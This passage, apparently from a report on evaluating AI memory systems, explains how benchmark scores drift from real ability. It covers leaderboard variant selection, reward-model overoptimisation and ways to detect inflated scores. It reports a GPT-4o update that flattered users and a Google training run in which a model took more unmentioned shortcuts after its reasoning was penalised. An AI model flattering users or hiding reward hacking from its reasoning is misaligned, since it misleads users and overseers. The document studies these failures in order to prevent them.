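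Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer contests than its commercial rivals. The scores of Meta's hidden variants are not public, so the researchers can't establish how much Meta gained from them.

### The best of 27 equal entries

Selection can raise a score even when there is nothing to choose between the entries. Suppose a company enters 27 copies of one model. Each copy's rating is the model's true level plus some luck, because it rests on a limited number of votes. If the luck is independent and normally distributed with standard error s, the highest rating will on average be

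true level + 2.0 × s

For 27 entries, the multiplier is the expected maximum of 27 draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two entries, 1.5 for ten, 1.9 for twenty and 2.2 for fifty, so the first few extra entries bring most of the benefit.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya Vision 8B in the real Arena without telling the operators. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Both ratings had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical entries should differ by about 12 points on average, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap.

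With the same standard error, the highest-scoring of 27 identical entries would appear about 22 points too high. A true lead of that size would be a small difference in quality, with the better model winning only 53% of its contests. On a crowded leaderboard, though, an extra 22 points could move an entry up several places.

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the one with the highest rating is genuine. Suppose their true levels also have a standard deviation of 11 points. The ratings then have a standard deviation of about 15.6 points, and the highest-rated of 27 variants scores about 31 points above the average. By the formula for regressional Goodhart, half of that lead is due to luck.

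This makes the simulations by Singh and colleagues harder to interpret. They report in the text that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but their summary gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. These figures can't describe the same simulation, because testing more variants should produce a larger gain. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If luck alone produced a standard deviation of 11 points, as in the experiment with identical copies, about five-sixths of the gain would come from real differences between variants. A company that picks its winner this way has mostly found the variant that Arena voters like best. Whether that variant is also the best model depends on how closely the voters' taste matches what the company's customers need.

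A second real experiment entered two versions of Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference in voters' preferences.

The Arena's operators replied to the study that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, not the highest score from private testing. This answers part of the criticism. If the released model's rating uses only new votes, it excludes the luck that raised its score in private testing. If the private votes still count but make up a quarter of the total, an excess of 22 points shrinks to about 5.5. Even with only new votes, a company that tested 27 variants on the voters' taste keeps an advantage over a rival that tested one. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish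 every variant's score permanently and limit how many private variants each company can test, for example to three at a time.

A developer who tries 27 settings of a memory system on LongMemEval makes the same kind of choice. With a standard error of about 1.8 points on its 500 questions, the best of 27 equally good settings could score up to 3.6 points too high. The excess would usually be smaller, because settings of one system tend to fail on the same questions. But unlike the Arena, which receives new votes, LongMemEval has a fixed set of questions, so the excess stays in the published score until someone tests the system on other data.

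### Learning the Arena's taste

Testing more private variants also gives a company more data, because a company that serves its own model to the Arena sees the prompts that visitors send it. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, running three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%.

To measure how much such data helps, they trained versions of a model on the same amount of material but with different shares of Arena data, then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought only limited benefits on other tasks. The experiment shows how much a company could gain by training this way, but it doesn't show that any particular company did so.

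MemPalace's rules for three failed LongMemEval questions were a much cruder version of training on Arena data. Arena data covers many varied requests, so training on it may really improve a chatbot's replies to people who ask similar things. A rule that favours sessions containing the name "Rachel" can help only the few users whose questions resemble the one it was written for.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

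OpenAI used ratings from its users to train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model worse by making it sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

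OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

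A modest increase in the weight given to user ratings can make training favour flattery over honesty, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest reply receives 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If ratings make up 40%, the honest reply receives 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training would favour flattery even though the underlying scores are the same. The order reverses when the weight on ratings passes one-third.

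The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it. None of the tests before launch measured sycophancy, but some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

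The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied on aggregate measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings. The result would have looked good whether the model had become more helpful or only more pleasing. The testers' judgment was less precise, but it did not depend on the ratings.

OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat problems such as deception and hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

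The explanation is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it includes no measurements that separate the effect of the rating signal from those of the other changes. One of those other changes concerned memory. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Developers of memory systems who relied on users' ratings could go wrong in the same way, because a user who has forgotten a fact can't tell a false memory from a true one. Such a user may well give a thumbs-up to a confident invention and a thumbs-down to "I have no record of that". Liu likewise praised Mem0's instruction not to say that no information was found because it made the experience smoother. A developer can delete a line like that from an answer prompt in a minute and compare the results. OpenAI's problem was harder to fix because the company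 had trained the behaviour into the model. New instructions reduced it, but OpenAI went back to an older model to remove it.

### Watching true quality fall

OpenAI had no direct measure of the true quality of GPT-4o's replies during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues built an artificial setting that had such a measure. They used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human judgment.

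1. A language model wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better reply in each pair.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons to predict the gold model's choices. These were the proxies.
3. The researchers optimised the language model's replies for a proxy's score.
4. They scored the resulting replies with the gold model, which had played no part in the optimisation.

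They optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they generated n replies with the language model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they used the proxy's scores to train the language model itself. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe how far the optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution of replies has changed:

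KL = average of log(probability of a reply after optimisation / probability before)

The average is over replies produced after optimisation, and KL is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, it depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The distance d in their formulas is the square root of KL. The gold score, R, relative to its starting value, followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

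reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimisation improves the replies at first, and β is how quickly exploiting the proxy's errors eats into the gain. Both depend on the method and on the proxy.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The following figures use invented values for best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

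| Replies to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gain without the β term | Gold score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

In this example, most of the possible improvement comes from the first ten replies. Beyond about 150, adding more replies to choose from makes the selected reply worse, because the reply with the highest proxy score is increasingly likely to be one whose score is too high.

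Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

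Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising a model for moving far from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

The main weakness is that the gold judge was itself a language model, with faults that human judges may not share. The pattern also appears without a separate reward model, in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of replies did not remove the problem, so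 the models were not simply learning to write more.

### When further optimisation stops helping

The size of a proxy's worst errors helps determine whether more optimisation is harmless, useless or harmful. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and distinguish light-tailed from heavy-tailed errors. Light-tailed errors become extremely rare as they get larger, as on a bell curve, while heavy-tailed errors become rare much more slowly, so very large ones still occur occasionally.

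If the errors are light-tailed, the best possible model under the penalty can reach any level of true quality once the penalty is weak enough. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, some models earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original model.

A hypothetical example shows why a KL penalty can't prevent the second outcome. Suppose the proxy overrates a reply by more than t points with probability 1/t². The original model then writes a reply overrated by more than 10,000 points once in 100 million replies. Now suppose training raises the frequency of such replies to 1% and keeps the relative probabilities of all other replies the same. The average reward rises by about 100 points or more, but 99% of replies are no different from before, and the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.13.

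A training process could instead look for replies overrated by more than a million points and produce them once in a thousand tries. The average reward would rise by about 1,000 points or more, but KL would fall to 0.02, so the penalty would be smaller even though the replies were more overrated. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 100 points would require a KL of at least 5,000.

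Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails. Heavy tails are therefore probably not why the gold score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. More likely, the errors were not independent of quality. If a proxy overrates a style that gets low gold scores, optimizing towards that style raises the proxy score and lowers the gold score. Kwa and colleagues point out that heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world, so the errors of future reward models may not be light-tailed.

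A LoCoMo score can't fail in this extreme way. The judge marks each reply right or wrong, so a mistake on one question changes the total by at most one point and can't outweigh hundreds of other replies. A judge can still reward vague answers, as GPT-4o mini did, but it has to do so on many questions to raise the score much.

Another limit comes from the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model,

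gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible replies, K is the KL that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that would suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data helps slowly. With p = 1 and plenty of KL to spend, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by only 11%.

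They tested the formula's general shape in a newer version of the gold-judge experiment. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains, both for best-of-n and for another optimisation method. The gold judge was again a model, and none of the models was near the frontier of late 2026.

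Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimisation to choosing among random draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons. The Arena calculation is similar, but its 27 entries were identical, so their whole gain was luck. By analogy, the number of questions in a memory benchmark limits how many choices a developer can sensibly base on them. MemPalace's 16 text patterns, for example, were based on only 30 preference questions.

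Researchers disagree about whether a developer can find the turning point in advance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a fixed limit on optimisation. It is a position paper and reports no experiments. Gao and colleagues predicted gold scores well beyond the range of their earlier data, which counts against the broadest form of this claim. But they needed gold scores to fit their curve, and a developer who has only the proxy sees only a score that keeps rising.

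Developers of memory systems are usually in that position, with a language-model judge as their proxy. Yu and colleagues had annotators correct the judge's marks on LoCoMo, which produced something like a gold score and reversed the order of two systems. A developer who compares a few dozen prompts by hand chooses from far fewer options than best-of-60,000, so a collapse like the one in the table is less likely. A program that wrote and tested thousands of prompts would probe the judge's weaknesses much more thoroughly.

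### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

The proxy can also be what a model writes about its own behaviour. Developers read models' written reasoning to look for reward hacking, where a model earns a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally also applied to this reasoning.

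Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, so the run's figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

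If the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in the number of shortcuts, the figures work out as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts, with the start set to 100 | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Hacking-related words, with the start set to 100 | 100 | 39 |

Hacking increased and unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, but someone who tracked only the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. The number of openly mentioned shortcuts fell by only about 10% on this estimate, so the model probably also used fewer of these words when it did mention one.

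The penalty was the likely cause, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Google did only one small run of each kind, so the exact percentages could easily differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The nearest equivalent in a memory system is removing expressions of doubt. The judge that Yu and colleagues used rejected some correct answers that came with a caution, so a developer could raise the score by telling the model to leave such cautions out. The memory would have as many gaps as before, but users would lose the warning.

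An instruction of this kind does not train the model to hide anything, so the developer can still read the model's reasoning to find out whether the evidence was missing. The developer can also remove the instruction. But if the developer used the judge's scores as a training reward and applied it to the reasoning as well as the answer, the model could learn to leave its doubts out of both. The developer would then lose the easiest way to tell a remembered answer from a guess.

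## How to tell that a score has stopped tracking the ability

A benchmark score can rise because the memory has improved or because the system has only become better at the test. Seven checks can help a team tell which. Some take an afternoon, while others take months and need people to mark answers by hand. Each tests a different link between the ability and the score, so a system can pass several and still fail another.

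### Run systems that ought to fail

Before testing a real memory system, the team runs a few trivial ones, each needing only a few lines of code, through the same harness. One returns nothing, one always replies "I don't know", one guesses without seeing the history, and one pastes in everything it can find. Their scores can't come from memory, so they are the baseline for every other score.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran trivial agents on τ-bench, which tests whether AI agents can handle customers' requests under a company's rules. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the harness counted them as solved if the agent left the database unchanged. Another trivial agent,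 which output all the data it could reach, passed 40%, because a few tasks only require the reply to contain a certain piece of text.

Declining an impossible request is correct, as is abstaining on an unanswerable question. The mistake was to count silence as a refusal and then report only a total score. Separate scores would have exposed the do-nothing agent, which would have had 100% on the impossible tasks and 0% on the rest. Emergence AI's two baselines served the same purpose for LongMemEval, where blind guessing earned 18.8%.

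Testing a system that ought to pass is just as useful, because its failures can reveal faults in the test. For *Ground Truth First*, a benchmark from the developer of the Veracium memory library, Spencer (2026) gave a model the complete history and had it attempt every generated question. It failed 5 of 220, which Spencer then removed. All five depended on something a third party had written in an email, which the model had declined to assert as fact. Zhu and colleagues found a worse case in OSWorld, a test of computer use. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, lowering a leading agent's score on the browser section by 28 points.

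Testing a model without memory doesn't reveal faults that only a competent system can exploit. Such a model scores below 1% on LoCoMo, even though the answer key contains errors and the judge can be lenient.

### Give the judge deliberately wrong answers

For this check, the team needs the judge's exact model, settings and prompt. It also needs several kinds of wrong answer to each question, including a wrong name, a wrong date, a vague reply, a list of every candidate, and a confident answer to an unanswerable question. The team reports how many of each kind the judge accepts, because a single rate can mislead. The 62.81% in the Penfield Labs audit, for example, mixed vague answers with specific errors, which the judge usually rejected.

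*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-pass rate as the share of true failures that a judge marks as successes. It argues that this rate matters more than overall agreement, because a false pass certifies a broken system while a false fail only leads to another try. On τ-bench, the judge's false-pass rate was 17.3% with general marking instructions and 11.5% with instructions developed from labelled examples. The paper describes the reduction as roughly half, but it is one-third, or three cases. If the two sets of instructions were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same set one time in four.

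The error rates also give a rough correction. If the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, then

true accuracy = (score − f) / (1 − f − m)

If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and all right ones, a score of 80% means a true accuracy of 71%. If the judge accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the same score means a true accuracy of 89%. To estimate how often the judge rejects right answers, the team also has to give it correct answers in unusual wording.

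The correction works only if the test answers resemble the ones the system really gives. Having a second model mark the same answers is a cheap way to find out whether a result depends on the judge. Spencer had DeepSeek V3.2 mark 8,985 answers that Claude Sonnet 5 had already marked. The two agreed on 88%, and DeepSeek was stricter in 1,029 of the 1,083 disagreements. Changing the judge reversed one comparison. With nine weeks of history, Claude gave Spencer's own design 93.2% and reading the whole history 88.9%, while DeepSeek gave them 80.2% and 84.0%. Nobody had yet marked these answers by hand, so Spencer did not name a winner. Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistake, so agreement alone does not show that their marks are correct.

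### Keep questions that nobody has tuned on

To detect tuning to particular questions, a team can set some questions aside before anyone reads a wrong answer, leave them unused until the system is final, and then compare the system's score on them with its score on the rest. The team should split the questions by user or conversation, because questions about one conversation share facts, and a fix for one can help with another. MemPalace's developers made their split after studying failures on all 500 questions, so their comparison could not reveal this tuning.

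A small held-out set can reveal only large drops in score. On 100 held-out questions, a system that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 4 points, so only a drop of about 8 points or more would stand out from chance. The held-out score also becomes less useful each time it influences a decision.

Spencer did better by fixing its design before generating the users for a second test. The design had been developed in response to earlier results on the first set of users, and Spencer labels its winning score of 96.8% on that set accordingly. On the six new users, the design again had the highest accuracy of the memory systems.

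Held-out questions from the same benchmark still share its judge, its question types and any habits of the people who wrote the answer key. Someone else's questions are more informative, and the easiest way to get them is to reword existing ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and given several chances, they solved at least one version of every task. Their average was only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

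That drop can happen without memorising, because a model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also kept only starting prompts that at least one model in a panel of five had failed, so the failure rates are higher than on everyday requests. But the stricter measure separated models that the usual one could not. Among the top five, the consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, while single-try scores differed by about two points.

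A memory benchmark could add variants of LongMemEval's question about the 45-minute commute. One variant would ask how many minutes the user spends travelling to work and back, and another would ask about the commute at a previous job, which the user never mentioned. A system would get credit only if it answered the original question and every variant correctly. A system that relied on a rule written for one phrase in one failed question would be unlikely to get credit.

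### Remove or swap one part at a time

An upgrade usually changes several things at once, and a single score can't show which change raised it. Suppose a new version, with a new memory and a new answer prompt, raises a score from 70% to 82%. If the new memory scores 72% with the old prompt, and the old memory scores 79% with the new prompt, most of the gain came from the prompt. This comparison takes two extra runs and a system whose parts can run separately. It would have shown how much of Mem0's improvement on LoCoMo came from its memory.

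*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tests every combination of three ways to store LoCoMo's conversations and three ways to search them. GPT-5-mini wrote all the answers.

| What the system stored | Search by meaning | Keyword search | Both searches, reordered by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
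| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |
| Average | 73.4% | 57.1% | 77.2% |

The choice of search method changed average accuracy by 20 points, while the choice of storage method changed it by about 6. With the search method held fixed, storage made a difference of 8 to 13 points, more than the 3 to 8 points given in the paper's text. A developer who changed both at once might have credited elaborate storage with gains that came from better search.

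Even this design does not separate every factor. Each search returned five items, but five session summaries contain much more text than five short facts. The reordering also used GPT-5.2, a stronger model than the one that wrote the answers.

Yuan and colleagues also had the model answer each question without memory, and a judge compared the two replies. With the best combination, memory improved 79.0% of the answers and made no difference to 6.6%. However, they prompted the model with memory to try its best even when the evidence was thin, but allowed the model without memory to decline. This probably mattered little on LoCoMo, where blind guesses almost never succeed, but on LongMemEval it could make the memory look more useful than it is.

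The most demanding swap replaces the memory with the full conversation, which outscored many systems on LoCoMo. Spencer added a control that uses about the same amount of text as the memory system. The layered design used about 1,800 tokens per question and scored 96.8%, compared with 97.9% for the whole history. An equal number of tokens taken from the most recent events scored 73.0%, so the design's advantage over this control came from how it selected and organised the text.

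Swapping parts shows only the effects of the parts the team thinks to swap. If every run uses the same wrong timestamps or the same lenient judge, all the comparisons have the same fault.

### Count right, wrong and abstained answers separately

Reporting the three counts takes almost no extra work, since the harness already has the answers. The counts show whether a score rose because the system knew more or because it abstained less often. Spencer's longer test shows why all three are necessary.

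| System | Right | Wrong statement | Wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered design | 840 | 124 | 8 |
| Search by meaning | 709 | 165 | 98 |

The layered design was right more often and made fewer false statements overall. But when it failed, it made a false statement 94% of the time, compared with 63% for the simple search, so its users would get almost no warning that an answer was wrong. Someone who saw only those two percentages would wrongly conclude that the simple search was safer.

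If the system also gives a confidence level for each answer, the team can test whether users could rely on those levels. The team can get them by asking the model for a percentage, or by asking the same question several times and taking the share of replies that agree. In the following invented example, a system answered ten questions and got six right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
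|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 10 points |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 27 points |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 3 points |

Expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

(4 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.267 + 3 × 0.033) / 10 = 0.13

The Brier score is calculated without grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The four answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each. At 60%, the right answer contributes 0.16 and the wrong ones 0.36 each. At 30%, the right answer contributes 0.49 and the wrong ones 0.09 each. The total is 1.59, so the average over the ten answers is 0.159. Lower is better on both measures.

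The error-coverage curve describes what would happen if the system abstained below a chosen confidence.

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Share of questions answered | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 70% | 29% |
| 30% | 100% | 40% |

A second system that also got six right but reported 60% confidence every time would have a calibration error of zero, better than the first system's 0.13. But its Brier score would be 0.24, worse than the first's 0.159, and 40% of its answers would be wrong at any coverage. A team that can report only one of these measures should therefore avoid calibration error. The curve of error rate against coverage is the easiest to act on, because a product manager can use it to see how many questions the system must decline to keep errors below a given level.

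All three need far more than ten answers. Calibration error is especially misleading in small samples, because luck can only add to it. If a perfectly calibrated system gave four answers at 50% confidence, its measured error would average about 0.19. These measures also depend on the judge's marks, so the judge's mistakes affect them too.

### Track a costly second measure across releases

A good second measure for a memory system is to have a person check its replies in real conversations against the record, with the users' consent. The team does this for every release and plots the result beside the benchmark score. If the benchmark score keeps rising while the human check stays flat or falls, the score has probably stopped tracking the ability. The experiments on reward models used the gold score in the same way to detect over-optimisation. To find the cause, the team can return to the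 last release at which both measures rose and swap parts.

Checking 200 replies by hand takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. With that many replies per release and accuracy near 80%, the change between two releases has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the team has to look for a trend over several releases. Reusing the same conversations would make the comparison more precise, but developers would gradually learn them.

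*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) shows that a benchmark score can change greatly while a second measure barely changes, although it compares memory set-ups rather than releases. Forty people chatted with an AI diary companion over four months and rated their sessions. Each of the 1,872 sessions used one of seven set-ups, chosen at random. Accuracy on questions from existing benchmarks ranged from 19.7% with only a summary of earlier chats to 70.1% with the whole history, but average satisfaction was practically the same in all seven set-ups.

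One user wrote that she would relax with the music the companion had recommended. The model had the whole history available, but it wished her a peaceful moment and mentioned none of it. When the researchers asked it directly, it named the artists. Across 72 such moments, it answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts but used only 7.9% of those facts in its natural replies.

Better memory may have helped users even though the ratings stayed flat. Every set-up included the summary, and memory clearly mattered in only 1.4% of the users' messages, so better recall had few chances to affect a session's rating. In 48 sessions where a user referred to something earlier, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher when the reply drew on it. Accuracy on direct questions was not linked to satisfaction in this way. Sumida and colleagues observed this pattern without controlling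 which replies succeeded, and the sample is small.

Flattery can raise user satisfaction, as it did with the GPT-4o update, so satisfaction is also the wrong second measure for honesty, and someone has to check the record instead.

### Give error margins

A margin takes one line of code and shows whether a lead could be luck. For percentages, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With n questions, a share p answered correctly, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

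(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

LoCoMo's smallest category has 96 questions. A system that gets 72 of them right scores 75%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 65.5% to 82.6%. For the same score on the 841-question category, the interval is 72.0% to 77.8%. If a system got all 96 questions right, the simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) would give a margin of zero, while Wilson's would give an interval of 96.2% to 100%. Penfield reports that 56% of the comparisons between systems within LoCoMo's categories are indistinguishable from noise.

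Overlapping confidence intervals don't rule out a real difference between two systems. If both answered the same questions, it is better to compare how many each system alone got right. Suppose one system leads by 8 questions out of 96. If it alone got 9 right and its rival alone got 1 right, equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. With counts of 14 and 6, the lead would be the same, but the chance would be about 12%.

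Margins of error are too narrow when a team counts the same evidence more than once. Spencer planted 14 false claims in users' email and tested each system three times on whether it would repeat each one as fact. One system never did in its 42 trials. Treating those trials as independent would suggest a failure rate below 7%, but Spencer counts only the 14 different claims and gives an upper limit of about 19%.

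Errors in the answer key add uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard of BIRD, a test of writing database queries, after finding that about 12% of a sample of its reference queries were wrong. The leader could then rank anywhere from first to 13th. Their correction assumes that every answer marked wrong against a faulty reference was right, which is unlikely. It raises one model's score from 6.3% to between 14.6% and 18.4%. It also pulls all the scores closer together and probably exaggerates the number of ties. A plain Wilson interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts only for chance in which questions were asked, and leaves out the judge, the answer key, the prompt and any tuning.

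### Penfield's ten principles

Better benchmarks would make some of these checks routine. Penfield's proposal calls for 400 questions in each of six categories. At 75% accuracy, that gives each category a margin of error of about 4 points, half that of LoCoMo's smallest category. Developers would run a standard track with a fixed answering model and prompt, and could report results from their own configuration separately. The standard track would have prevented most of the dispute between Mem0 and Zep, because neither company's score could have combined the effect of a new prompt with the effect of its memory system. The proposal also requires developers to report how much text their system sends to the answering model.

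Other parts of the proposal need more work. The judge must reject more than 95% of deliberately wrong answers, but a judge that rejected everything would meet that target, so the proposal also needs a minimum acceptance rate for right answers. The target for errors in the answer key is below 1%, and confirming that with 95% confidence would take a random sample of about 300 questions with no errors. The history would be one to two million tokens long so that it exceeds what a model can take in, but some models already accept a million. A full-context baseline on a history of 1.5 million tokens would process 3.6 billion tokens for the 2,400 questions, unless the provider reuses earlier computation.

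The marks for abstaining fail at their purpose, which is to score a system that knows its limits above one that invents answers. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1 point, an unneeded "I don't know" earns 0.10 and a wrong answer earns 0, so guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above 10%. If two systems are unsure about 100 such questions, one that guesses with a 20% success rate earns 20 points and makes 80 false statements, while one that abstains earns 10 points.

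The sixth category, unanswerable questions, discourages guessing more than the 0.10 points for abstaining on an answerable question. If a correct refusal in that category earns a full point and a system can't tell which questions are unanswerable, abstaining earns an average of 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.10, or 0.25 points. A guess then needs more than a 25% chance of being right to score higher on average. Penfield could raise the threshold on answerable questions to 50% by deducting 0.8 points for each wrong answer.

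### Benchmarks built from known facts

LoCoMo's developers generated conversations first and then wrote the questions, which is how a wrong Sunday could enter the answer key. Spencer reverses the order. A program first invents a user's life as a list of facts, each with the dates it starts and stops being true. A language model writes chats and emails that contain those facts, and another step checks that each fact appears. The program then makes the questions and answers from the original list.

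The answer key can't contain misreadings of the conversation, and the list of facts also lets researchers locate errors. When a system had stored the underlying fact badly, it missed the question 24.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when it had stored the fact cleanly. An ordinary benchmark can't separate these cases. But the same model marked both the stored facts and the answers, so some of the link may come from how that model marks.

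The program can also lengthen a user's history. With three weeks of history, a short summary that a model keeps within a fixed size scored 81.2%, and a graph of facts scored 75.9%. With nine weeks, the graph scored 90.4% and the summary 78.4%, because the summary had discarded early facts to stay within its size limit. A benchmark with only short histories would have ranked the summary higher, even though the graph did better with the longer history.

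The text is the weak point because a language model can add details that are not on the list, and the checking step detects only missing facts. Spencer found one invented detail. Such a detail could make an "unanswerable" question answerable, or make a well-supported answer count as wrong. The invented users are also tidier than real ones. Spencer had released Veracium when the paper appeared but was still preparing the generator, conversations and logs, so outsiders could not yet repeat the tests.

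*MemCog* (2026) also starts from facts, giving each invented user 60 of them, spread over 20 sessions. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark from October, keeps the older order, in which it plans what kinds of change should occur, generates the conversations, and then derives the answers from what the speakers wrote. Nine annotators review the result. This avoids the problem of invented details but depends on the annotators to catch errors. It would be safer to combine the two methods by taking the answers from a list of facts and having people check the text for anything it has added.

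### Whether the test measures memory at all

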